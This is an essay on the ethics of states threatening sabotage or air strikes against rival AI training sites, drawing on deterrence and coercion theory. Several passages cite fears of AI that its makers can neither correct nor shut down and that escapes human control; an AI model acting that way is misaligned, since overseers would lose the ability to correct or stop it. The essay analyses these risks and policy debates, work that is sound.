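# The Ethics of Threatening to Disable or Sabotage Rival AI Projects

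## What is being threatened, and by whom

Since 2023 several writers on AI and national security have argued that states must be ready to stop one another from building the most powerful AI systems, by sabotage and in the last resort by air strike. Others predict that states will do this whether or not anyone recommends it. Most of these writers hope that the threat alone will be enough. Whether a state may make such a threat is a question in the ethics of deterrence, which philosophers and theologians worked out mostly during the Cold War, when the threat was to destroy cities with nuclear weapons. The AI case is only partly like the nuclear one, and where the two are alike depends on what a saboteur would attack, why a state would want to attack it, and what the proposals contain.

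### What there is to attack

A current AI system is essentially a very large set of numbers. To train it, developers use computers to process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the numbers little by little, over weeks or months, until the system performs well. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in buildings called data centres, which need cooling and a great deal of electricity. After training, developers need chips again to run the system for users. People in the field call all of these resources compute. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, defines compute as the specialised chips, data centres and technical infrastructure that developers need to train and deploy advanced AI (CNAS 2025).

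Strategists take an interest in compute because it is the part of an AI project that an outsider can find and break. A large data centre stands in one place, unlike a research idea, which many people may know and copy. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes such buildings as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centre facilities in the Middle East belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had picked the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was at war at the time, and that reason would not justify a peacetime strike on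 a data centre because of what its owner might one day train there.

### Two fears

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs at a human level across many kinds of tasks. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state might fear a rival's progress towards either for two separate reasons.

One danger is that whoever succeeds in building AGI will dominate everyone else. In a commentary, the Institute for Law and AI imagines a country using AGI to turn the equivalent of 100 million codebreakers of Alan Turing's ability on its enemies' cyber defences. That country might win a war against any other, perhaps against all the others together, and might be tempted to start one before they caught up. But the institute adds that at least two states, the United States and Russia, could still answer a conquest with nuclear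 weapons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (Stokes et al., 2026) is more sceptical. It argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would have to find specific valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work.

The other fear is that a developer racing to be first may skimp on precautions and produce a system that its makers can neither correct nor shut down. The damage would not stop at the developer's borders. This is no longer a fringe worry among security professionals. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed national security professionals and found that 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050, 40% put the chance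 at five percent or more. These figures are decent evidence of what the people who would advise on a strike fear, though they are poor evidence of how likely the disaster is.

A state that fears domination should worry most about a careful and competent rival, since that rival is the likeliest to end up with a system that obeys it, while a state that fears loss of control should worry most about a careless one. Better techniques for keeping AI under control would therefore reduce the fear of an accident but increase the fear of conquest. A's moral complaint against B also depends on which fear is at issue. If the danger is that B's project escapes everyone's control, B's own citizens are among the people at risk, and A has some basis for claiming to act partly for them. If the danger is that B's project succeeds, A is defending its own position, and B can reply that A's project threatens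 B in the same way.

Neither fear has to lead to a threat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the same worry about strategic disaster on the way to AGI and proposes that the United States make itself harder to hurt. The plan aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. This alternative matters because a threat is harder to justify when a milder measure would work.

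### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence discourages people from an act by changing what they expect to come of it. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed. A good vault discourages burglars because they expect to leave with nothing. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act as feasible as before but threatens a penalty for it, such as prison.

Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment. It centres on the "second strike", the retaliation a state can still launch after absorbing an attack. That retaliation saves none of the attack's victims. This has troubled moralists because, if deterrence fails, carrying out the threat seems to achieve nothing except more death.

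A threat to disable a training site is a threat of denial. If A wrecks the machines B needs, B gets its system later or not at all, so carrying out the threat still serves A's purpose in making it. The threat is also partly one of punishment, because B would lose costly buildings and possibly lives, and A may be counting on B's dread of those losses. The further a threat reaches beyond the AI project itself, the more it turns into punishment.

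### The proposals

The first prominent call for air strikes came in March 2023 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had warned about superhuman AI for two decades. His article in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, mainly calls for a treaty. He wanted states to shut down all large training runs and large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI), and to cap the computing power that anyone may use for training. The cap would fall as training methods grew more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt, and the parties to the treaty would track every GPU sold.

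The sentence that drew attention proposes that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, states should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". A later draft treaty calls roughly this kind of enforcement "protective actions".

Yudkowsky fears loss of control, and he tells readers to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests. The states making the threat would have bound themselves to the rule they were enforcing. But the target he names is a country outside the agreement. It never accepted the rule, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a promise.

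*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers every state if it loses control of the system in its hurry, and threatens the survival of its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes, and in the paper's view AI projects are easy enough to disrupt that they could. The paper concludes that the great powers are already approaching a standoff like nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction. In this standoff, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance.

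Sabotage here covers a good deal. The authors arrange the options as an escalation ladder, on which each rung does more harm and carries a greater risk of war than the rung below:

1. spying on the rival's project;
2. covert sabotage that degrades its training runs;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or on the power that feeds them;
4. kinetic attacks, meaning attacks with physical force such as missiles, on the same facilities;
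5. in dire circumstances, threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They consider kinetic attacks probably unnecessary. In the terms above, the second, third and fourth rungs are chiefly denial and the fifth is punishment.

The authors say they are describing a dynamic and do not advocate attacks. Others have read them the same way. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney restates their argument as a forecast of what frightened great powers will do. Whether the forecast is right and whether the standoff would hold are separate questions. As a description, the dilemma only explains why a state would feel driven to sabotage its rival, which does not settle whether sabotage is morally permissible.

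But the description is also partly advice. Part of the paper concerns how states could keep a MAIM standoff stable, for instance by making the escalation ladder clear to one another in advance, which amounts to recommending that the threat be effective. The paper's summary also circulates in two versions, one saying that states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects" and the other that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The first is a prediction of attacks, which could come without any warning, while the second is a prediction of threats. Someone can sincerely oppose the attacks and still favour the threats, and much of the moral difficulty is whether that position is coherent.

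*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already here. Stokes, a former White House official who is now deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program, does not predict that AGI will arrive. One of his nine recommendations is that Washington use a scenario exercise to rehearse deciding when and how it would intervene against Chinese work on AGI. Another is diplomatic channels with China about AI. A third is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which Stokes thinks is justified "legally and normatively" by China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property. Even if that argument justifies theft, it would not justify missile strikes.

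Stokes discusses bombing in the report itself, although the executive summary doesn't mention strikes. Press accounts have left some confusion about this because he also spoke at an online event on 3 September. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's passage on "kinetic attacks", which Stokes explains as destroying things with missiles and bombs. He ranks them as the last and most dangerous option, after sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the same report on how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems.

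The remark about learning to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" comes from the event, as does Stokes's advice that American agencies start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. At least one press account runs these spoken remarks together with the report's text as if they were a single passage. TechRadar's headline goes well beyond the report, which discusses strikes as an option for Washington to consider but formally recommends only the exercise.

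Critics in both countries objected to the idea. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a non-profit in Washington, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centres over what China might or might not use them for. In Beijing, the state-run newspaper Global Times published a furious reply, though it was a polemic and not an official statement. It objects to the kind of target, calling talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism"; to the risk, since both countries have nuclear weapons; and to the precedent, warning that the global digital order will collapse once a state may label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". TechRadar asks whether, if the danger of Chinese AGI could justify bombing China's data centres, the danger of American AGI would justify China in bombing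 America's. Anyone who accepts the first but rejects the second has to name a relevant difference between the two countries.

### States A and B

None of these documents is a threat, since no private author can commit a state to anything. Yudkowsky asks states to be willing to strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about what states may threaten, and Stokes wants officials to work out in advance when they would intervene. A simple case in which a state has actually made such a threat helps with the moral argument.

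Suppose State A publicly specifies a level of AI development as a red line and announces that it will disable State B's largest training site if B crosses it. The two states are at peace, and technicians work at the site day and night. A would much prefer that B stop short of the line.

A's announcement is a conditional threat, a declaration that one will harm another party's interests if that party does, or fails to do, a stated thing. The threat may reflect a conditional intention, which is a settled decision to do something if a stated condition comes about. People who argue over MAIM often confuse three questions about A. Would it be wrong for A to disable the site if B crossed the line? Is it wrong for A to intend this now, when B has not crossed it? And is it wrong for A to announce it?

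A could do any one of these things without the other two. It could sabotage the site on the spur of the moment, without warning. It could plan an attack and intend to carry it out, but say nothing. It could also bluff by announcing an attack it has privately decided never to make. If the threat succeeds, B stays on its side of the red line and A does not attack, so there is no sabotage to judge, but we can still judge what A intended and what it announced.

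## How a threat can be wrong even if it is never carried out

People object to threats even when nobody carries them out. In *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, White (2017) imagines Green telling Brown to stay out of Malibu or be sorry. Brown stays away and Green never touches him, yet most of us think Green has wronged Brown, unless there is some special justification.

Threats between states have received less scrutiny. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018) treats a threat of armed force as a speech act, an action performed by speaking, like making a promise or giving an order. On this view, the threat must be morally judged separately from the war it might lead to. The article also cites the "gunboat diplomacy" of the Western colonial powers, who sent warships into East Asian ports and threatened to shell them unless the rulers signed treaties giving foreigners special legal rights.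 Even when a ruler signed in time to prevent the shelling, his country lost some of its independence.

### Threats, warnings, offers and predictions

State A threatens state B when it says, "If you cross the line, we will disable your site." If A's spies learn that a third state, C, plans to attack the site, and A tells B, A is giving a warning. B might lose as much to C as it would to A, and might change its plans as fast, but A has done B a favour. If A says it will sell B advanced chips provided B stops short of the line, it is making an offer. An analyst in A who writes in a journal that frightened states usually sabotage their rivals is making a prediction and asks nothing of B.

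Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robber and a travel agent both say, in effect, that they will do a certain thing if and only if you do another. The usual test is to compare the outcome the recipient likes less with a baseline, which is how things would have stood without the proposal. The robber makes his victim worse off, because people normally keep both their money and their health. A customer who turns down the travel agent is no worse off, because people don't normally get free holidays. A's announcement is a threat because B normally runs its site undisturbed.

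*Why coercion is wrong when it’s wrong* adds a less obvious condition, that a threatener announces an intention he did not have before announcing it. A mugger meets this condition, since he has no reason to shoot you apart from wanting your wallet. A may not meet it. Wrecking the site would serve A's purpose even without a threat, so A may have already decided to do it and now be telling B. On this account, A would then be warning B about its own plans rather than threatening B. That seems too lenient, because A can still change its mind and is telling B in order to get its way. Still, if A is going to attack anyway, B is better off knowing.

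Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly making a prediction when they call MAIM the "default regime" and write that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". But a government planning such a project could also read this as a warning from a third party.

Their prediction would become a threat if A's foreign minister repeated it. The minister would be talking about a decision of A's own government as though the government had no control over it. White replies that a coercer cannot reasonably treat her own announced intention as just another circumstance the other person has to deal with, because she decides whether to act on it.

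### When a threat is coercion

The modern debate about coercion started with a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On a simplified version of his account, A coerces B if A wants to keep B from doing something and tells B it will impose a consequence that makes the act less attractive, and B believes this and refrains partly to avoid the consequence. If B carries on, or stops only because its money has run out, A has merely attempted coercion. Some philosophers reject the requirement that the threat succeed, because the description of A's conduct would then depend on how brave B is.

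Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events, where "expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what we think ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and "threat" is surely the right verdict. When the two baselines differ, Nozick says we should use the one the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten at all.

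Talk of a default regime can lead to the same mistake. Even if sabotage really is what happens to states that race for superintelligence, so that B should expect to lose its site, that expectation doesn't show that anyone has a right to attack. A's promise to leave the site alone in return for restraint can look generous compared with the expected attack. But B would prefer the baseline without sabotage, so by Nozick's rule A is threatening B.

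Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) sets two tests. A coerces B only if A proposes to make B worse off than B ought to be, which usually means violating B's rights, and B has no reasonable choice but to give in. Garnett's *Coercion* (2018) gives two cases that show why rights seem to matter. A private pharmacist asks a customer for a fair $50 for an urgent medicine. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense it free, demands $50 for himself. The customer must pay $50 or go without in both cases, but only the public pharmacist coerces her, because she already had a right to the medicine. On Wertheimer's tests, we can't say whether A coerces B until we know what B has a right to do. A threat against one site of a large power might also fail the second test, because the power could accept the loss rather than give in. The threat would then be wrongful without being coercive.

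Other philosophers want a definition of coercion that contains no moral judgement. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the kind of example they favour: a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer seems to coerce the gunman just as a robber coerces his victim, although the officer is in the right. Joel Feinberg considers how much pressure the victim feels, while Scott Anderson considers whether one party uses its greater power to restrict what the other can do. By either standard, A probably coerces B if the site matters enough to B, and we must then ask whether the coercion is justified.

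Garnett thinks both sides describe something real. Coercion can wrong a person, and it can also be bad for them because it subjects them to another's will. A driver who stays sober only because he fears a fair fine has no right to drive drunk, so the law does not wrong him, but he is still bending to someone else's will. Similarly, even if B has no right to cross A's line, there is something bad about B's people having to arrange their affairs to suit A.

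A third group of theories judges the threat by the threatened act. White counts T. M. Scanlon, Japa Pallikkathayil and James Shaw among those who accept a strict match, on which A wrongs B by threatening an attack if and only if the attack itself would be wrong. For Scanlon, then, whether A's threat wrongs B depends on whether A may disable the site. His book *Moral Dimensions* also distinguishes the permissibility of an act from the meaning of the way someone does it, as the London Review of Books' *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts* explains. A might therefore make a permissible threat contemptuously, and B would have good reason to resent the contempt.

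Whether a threat is wrong depends partly on whether the threatened act would be wrong. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee who hands in his reports late, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even if he would much rather lose the tyres than the job. White explains this in terms of responsibility. The supervisor is responsible for not slashing anyone's tyres. When she makes the slashing depend on his reports, she shifts that responsibility onto him, and he shouldn't have to bear it. Likewise, if disabling B's site would be wrong, A's threat to disable it shifts A's responsibility onto B. A ought to refrain from the attack in any case, but B now has to give up part of its research to prevent it.

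### Whether B has a right to build superintelligence

Most of these accounts depend on what B is entitled to do. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka describes a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. Kavka then supposes that you stole the money from him, and that taking it back at gunpoint is his only way to pay for an emergency operation that will save his child. In that case, Kavka says, it is no longer clear that the gunman is wrong even to intend to shoot. White is more cautious, and holds that there is still a presumption against my threatening to do something wrong, even to stop you from doing something you are obliged not to do. My reasons may outweigh that presumption, but I should try less objectionable means first.

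Kant argued that coercion is justified when it prevents a violation of rights, because it then hinders a hindrance to freedom. But he was writing about law, and he thought that people without a common authority have no judge to settle disputes about their rights. A and B have no such judge to decide whether B is the thief in Kavka's story, as A will say, or A is an ordinary gunman, as B will say.

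B's case rests mainly on sovereignty. States normally decide what research to allow on their territory, and B has signed nothing that forbids this project. Its citizens may want what the system could bring them, such as new medicines. If A is training similar systems, B's project may also be its best protection against A. Finally, having the power to conquer others is different from using it. Plenty of countries have armies that could overrun a neighbour, but that alone does not give the neighbour a right to bomb their barracks.

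The main argument against B is that the danger would extend beyond its borders. A tenant can do much as he likes in his own flat, but he can't store dynamite there. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would very probably lose control of AI systems left to design their own successors at full speed. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere, and they fear that states in an AI race would accept a risk of ten percent or more. Nearly everyone who would bear that risk lives outside B, and B has not asked whether they accept it.

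If the danger is anything like that large, neither B nor any other state has a right to go ahead. But B's scientists may sincerely believe that the danger is thousands of times smaller. The argument then shows that B owes other countries evidence, but not that A gets to judge it.

The fear of domination may also support a separate argument, that no state, A included, has a right to sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the advantage such a state would have to that of the Conquistadors over the Aztecs. If so great an advantage is a reason to deny every state that control, A can consistently tell B that neither of them may build superintelligence.

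So B probably has no right to run a serious risk of losing control, and it may well have a right to develop systems that it can control, as long as it isn't seeking a monopoly. A therefore has to be careful where it draws its red line. If A sets the line low, to be on the safe side or to hold back B's companies, the threat will also forbid work that B has every right to do, and to that extent A is coercing B even on Wertheimer's stricter definition. (Whether B's wrongdoing would make it liable to an actual attack is a further question.)

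### The blackmail puzzle

Now suppose that B is about to cross a line that it has no right to cross, and that A is permitted to disable the site. This does not imply that A may threaten to disable it, because blackmail shows that it can be wrong to threaten something one is permitted to do.

In White's version, Red knows that Gold is having an affair. Even if Red may tell Gold's spouse, Red may not demand money for keeping quiet. This is puzzling, because Red is threatening to do something permissible. White argues that telling the spouse would cause a lot of pain, so Red should decide whether to tell by considering whether the pain is worth it. Demanding money makes the decision depend on whether Gold pays, which is irrelevant to that question. White adds that threatening to tell the spouse unless Gold confesses seems much less objectionable. Kiener describes a similar view, that the threat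 is wrong because it unduly connects the threatened act to the demand.

The same test applies to A. Suppose A announces that it will disable the site unless B gives up its claim to a disputed island. The danger from B's project is what would justify the attack, and the project is no safer once A has the island. A is willing to let the danger continue in exchange for territory. A demand that B stop, or that it let inspectors in, is closer to telling Gold to confess, because it concerns the danger that would make the attack permissible. The case is harder if A tells B to stop while continuing its own project past the line. The demand still concerns the danger, but B can fairly doubt that danger is what A cares about.

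Some philosophers deny that blackmail involves a permissible act at all. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* argues that the blackmailer would be revealing the secret in order to harm his victim, and that this can make the revelation itself wrong. This solution requires that motives help determine what is permissible, which many moral theorists reject. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) also objects to the resulting bargain, calling the proposal coercive and the agreement fraudulent. Whichever paper is right, A has to defend its demand as well as the attack it threatens.

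A threat can be wrong even when carrying it out would mainly hurt the threatener. White imagines an author who tells a woman he will burn the only copy of his manuscript unless she goes out with him. He may burn it, but it is wrong for him to make her responsible for his career. A does something similar if it threatens a general war that would ruin A too.

Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, raises the opposite possibility, that an otherwise impermissible act might become permissible because it carries out a threat one was justified in making. A could appeal to this argument, but it is hard to see how being justified in making the threat could take away the technicians' claim not to be killed.

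### Fear, error and hostages

The technicians and the people who live near the site have a complaint, as well as B's government. They didn't choose the project, and they live under the threat for as long as it works. White argues that part of the point of having rights over one's body and property is the security to make plans. A credible threat takes away some of that security before anybody violates those rights, even if A is bluffing. When Gray threatens to break Black's finger, Black's complaint seems to be the same whether or not Gray means it, so the wrong to Black can't consist only in Gray's intention (which the natural-law tradition condemns for reasons of its own). *On the immorality of threatening* argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way.

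A's citizens may also be afraid of what B is building. Their fear can help justify the threat, but it doesn't reduce the technicians' fear.

A threat also creates a risk of mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect to lose its project if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". That belief could be false, and with several nervous governments watching, B's safety depends on the judgement of the most nervous one. Hendrycks and colleagues also observe that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur's work may pass for an ordinary fault. B might likewise mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against A for something A never did. The paper recommends inspections and clear signals to prevent such misreadings, and a state that made the threat without these measures would expose people to considerable needless danger.

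Gerald Dworkin, whose objections to nuclear deterrence Kavka discusses, held that anyone who makes such a threat must be able to justify it to the people it endangers by showing that those people benefit overall. Kavka thinks this standard is too strict. We quarantine people with contagious diseases even though they may be worse off for it, and we allow cars even though non-drivers may be worse off. He thinks it is enough if the gains to some people sufficiently outweigh the losses to others.

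A might pass even Dworkin's test if it fears loss of control, because the threat may also make B's technicians safer. It is unlikely to pass if it fears only being dominated.

Dworkin also objected to using people as a means. He compared two imaginary defences against missiles. One sends them back to where they came from, which may be near a town. The other can send them anywhere, and its owner aims them at cities to frighten the enemy. Dworkin accepted the first and condemned the second, even if the same number of civilians might die. If the enemy moved its missile bases far from the towns, the first defender would accept weaker deterrence and leave the towns alone, while the second would keep aiming at them. Kavka grants that this reveals a difference in character but denies that the second defender must be acting wrongly. He thinks that if the alternative is bad enough, someone may throw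 a stick of dynamite out of the window to save his family, even though this endangers passers-by.

The example helps Kavka less than he supposes. The man with the dynamite would be delighted if the street were empty, but the second defender needs people in the cities.

To apply Dworkin's question to A, suppose B evacuates the site and leaves the machines running. If A is threatening only to stop the training, A loses nothing by the evacuation, and the technicians were never hostages. If A would then look for another target with people in it, they were hostages. Threats against things unrelated to AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues place at the top of their escalation ladder, are even more suspect. Destroying B's ports, for example, wouldn't stop the training, so threatening them is useful to A only because B cares about the ports and the people who work there. White would add that A also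 wrongs B's leaders, since in his example Gray wrongs Black by threatening to hurt Blue.

B can make matters worse by building its data centre in a city, where any attack would endanger people nearby. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites for this reason. A threat to disable machines in a desert, after giving the staff time to leave, would hold almost nobody hostage.

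## The natural-law case that intending a wrong is itself wrong

B's technicians have much the same complaint about A's threat whether or not A is bluffing, but natural-law theorists start with whether A intends to carry it out. Natural law is a tradition whose best-known figure is the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Its followers believe that people can work out by reason how to respect basic human goods such as life, and that some kinds of act never respect them. They hold that A does wrong as soon as it sincerely decides to commit such an act if B crosses the red line, even if B never goes near the line or nobody outside A's government ever learns of the decision.

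### The argument

This verdict depends on the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that if it would be wrong to do something under certain conditions, it is also wrong to intend to do it should those conditions arise. *Nuclear Deterrence and Wrongful Intentions* (1989), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Wisconsin, defends the principle for every situation. Pustoszkin, in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, lists the British philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Anthony Kenny among its modern supporters and notes that scholars trace it to Aquinas and Peter Abelard. The principle fits what most of us think about ordinary crimes. If a man buys a gun and chooses the place for a murder, but something stops him, we still think he is wicked.

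The fullest use of the principle against deterrence is *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by the legal philosopher John Finnis, the philosopher Joseph Boyle and the theologian Germain Grisez. They were writing about Western threats to destroy Soviet cities. Their central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some acts are always wrong, whatever good might come of them, and the clearest example is intentionally killing innocent people.
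2. A state that sincerely threatens to kill innocent people if its enemy attacks has a conditional intention to kill them.
3. To form that intention is already to choose the killing, should the enemy attack, and it is wrong to choose what one may not do.
4. So the sincere threat is wrong, even if it works and nobody dies.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls an argument of this kind the "Deontologist's Argument" (a deontologist thinks that acts can be wrong in themselves, apart from their results). He thinks it is probably the most widely accepted moral objection to nuclear deterrence, but he and Kavka both reject it.

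In 1956, Anscombe defended the absolute ban on killing the innocent when she tried to stop Oxford from giving Harry Truman an honorary degree because he had authorised the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (*On Nuclear Deterrence*, 2012). She was willing to grant that the bombs had probably saved many lives, given that the Allies were insisting on unconditional surrender. But she called the bombings murder because Truman had chosen to kill innocent people as a means to his ends.

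"Innocent" in this debate refers to what people are doing, not whether they are good. A review of the 1987 book in The New York Review of Books defines the innocent as those who are not fighting and who would be doing what they do even if no war were in prospect. Farm workers qualify, as do soldiers who have surrendered. By this definition the technicians at B's site are plainly innocent, since A and B are at peace. In *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, another review of the book, Hanink defines the innocent as those who do not directly contribute to wrongful aggression. This gives A more room to argue that the technicians are not innocent, because A may describe the project itself as aggression.

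Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also believed that the West had a serious duty to resist the Soviet Union, and they didn't expect giving up the bomb to turn out well. At best they foresaw the limited independence that Finland then had, and at worst the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They denied that the duty to resist contradicted their case for giving up the bomb. Doctors have a duty to care for patients with kidney failure, but must let them die if the only way to save them is to take kidneys from people who have not consented. Someone can have a duty and still not be allowed to use the only means of fulfilling it. The same reasoning would apply to a state that fears domination by a rival's AI.

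In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may override the ban only in a supreme emergency, when defeat would mean the end of a civilised way of life, as Britain had reason to fear in 1940. Superintelligence would be a better candidate for this exception than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union if it endangered everyone alive. Finnis and his co-authors reply that Walzer has adopted consequentialism (the view that the right act is the one with the best results) for a single case, and they think it is false in every case.

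One of their reasons is that people can't compare whole futures in the way the theory requires. Hanink illustrates this with two arguments common at the time. One is that the deterrent is the lesser evil because without it the West would fall under Soviet rule. The other is that giving it up is the lesser evil because somebody will eventually fire the missiles. But this shows only that the comparison is hard, not that neither outcome would be worse. Somebody who had to choose between the two would want to know whether one was.

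The theologian James Turner Johnson raises a different objection to the ban. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance*, he writes that the book's argument is so compelling within its own framework "that it hardly matters that it is wrong". He thinks the three authors have confused a principle that developed historically, for prudential reasons, with the absolute command not to slay the innocent and righteous. If he is right, states may revise the principle as circumstances change, and the argument against deterrence becomes much weaker.

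### Hoping never to act

Western leaders didn't want to burn cities. They made the threat so that they would never have to carry it out, and it can therefore seem unfair to treat them as if they had chosen a massacre. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez answer with the example of a bank robber who takes a hostage and means to kill him if the guards attack. The robber expects the guards to hold back, would much rather not kill anyone, and makes the threat only to keep them from attacking. The same could be said of a government with nuclear weapons. Yet we don't think this clears the robber, because whatever he hopes, he has decided to kill the hostage if the guards attack.

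Hanink argues that the decision matters even if nothing follows from it, because an act changes the person who does it as well as the world, and the person changes when he decides. Someone who resolves to kill innocent people if the need arises has already taken on the character of a murderer. In Pustoszkin's account, Kenny adds that nobody can intend to do something he is convinced he will never do. So a leader who sincerely intends to retaliate must think that he might, however much he hopes he won't.

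A conditional intention is still a real intention. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, points out that most intentions are conditional to some extent. He intends to repay a loan, but not if the lender forgives it. People's conduct also shows that their conditional intentions are real, because they prepare to act if the condition comes about and keep watch for it. The nuclear powers did both, spending decades building early-warning systems and drawing up lists of targets. President Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that his "intention was firm" to launch the bombers on trustworthy evidence of a general attack.

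The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey made the point with a more outlandish example. Suppose nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be a wicked way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly. Walzer replied that the babies are already suffering because they are tied to cars. The people of Moscow and New York lived under a nuclear threat, but they were not physically restrained, and most of them got on with their lives.

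I would expect the bank robber to face the same reply, since he has already seized his hostage.

We can remove that feature by supposing that the robber tiptoes past a sleeping watchman, intending to shoot him if he wakes, and that the watchman does not wake. Most people would still condemn the robber. It is less clear whether they would be condemning something he did or his character, and critics of the principle put great weight on that difference.

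### Bluffing

The argument condemns only sincere threats, so a government might try to make the threat without intending to carry it out. A president could promise retaliation in public and privately resolve never to order it. The French Catholic bishops seem to have had something like this in mind in November 1983. The New York Review of Books describes their statement as holding both that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction and that Christians could never carry out the threat.

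Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reply that even if the president is bluffing, nuclear deterrence still involves a real intention to retaliate. The president can't tell the missile submarine crews that it's a bluff, because the secret would soon get out, so the crews have to be really willing to fire. Finnis and his colleagues call deterrence a "social act" because it takes the work of tens of thousands of people and the political support of many more. These people support the policy the government announced, which is to retaliate.

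McMahan thinks this reply proves too much. If it is wrong to intend a massacre, he argues, then so is planting that intention in other people, so a deontologist has to condemn the bluff as severely as the real threat, even though under the bluff there is no chance that the president will give the order. Dworkin answers that two acts can both be wrong without being equally wrong. It is worse to fire a pistol loaded with six bullets at a baby than one loaded with five, but nobody may do either. He also thinks the crews intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate.

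Dworkin is surely right that the bluff is the lesser wrong, but his point about the crews is less convincing. Britain is a good test case because each new prime minister writes secret letters telling the crews of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack kills the prime minister and the deputy. According to Pustoszkin, officials destroy these letters unread at the end of each term. The crew don't know what their letter says, and it might well say not to fire, so it is true that they have decided only to follow it. But they know that it may order them to destroy a city, and they have agreed in advance to do so if it does. They are in much the same position as a hired killer who hasn't yet opened the envelope with the victim's name.

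A government could avoid corrupting its crews by making retaliation automatic, but then the people who build the machine make the whole choice themselves. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that if retaliating would be wrong, building a machine that is bound to retaliate must also be wrong, provided there is a real chance of an attack.

State A would find it easier to bluff than a nuclear power does. If A threatens a missile strike, it needs a crew with orders, and the reply about submarines applies. If it threatens a covert cyberattack, it may need only a small team, whose work outsiders expect to be secret. A could claim to have a way into B's site when it has none. Nobody in A would then intend to disable anything, because nobody would have the means. Natural lawyers who follow Augustine and Aquinas would still object, since both held that every lie is wrong. But their objection would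 be to lying, which is much less serious than murder.

### Open options and uncertainty

A government might also adopt the policy of "mere possession" that Dworkin describes, keeping its whole arsenal and making clear that it has no plans either to use it or not to use it. It would then be making no threat and have no settled intention.

In practice it is hard to keep such a decision open. Hanink reports the authors' answer that the military preparations and political support behind a deterrent go far beyond possession and invite a fixed intention. A crew practises a particular launch at particular targets and must be willing to launch if ordered. The leader isn't innocent either, because if the act is murder, someone who says he will decide when the time comes has not yet ruled out murder.

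That last point is much weaker when the act is not always wrong. A may not know whether it would be right to disable B's site, because that depends on what B is building and who would be inside. It is then sensible for A to leave the decision open. A would be in a worse position if it had already decided to attack whatever the facts turned out to be.

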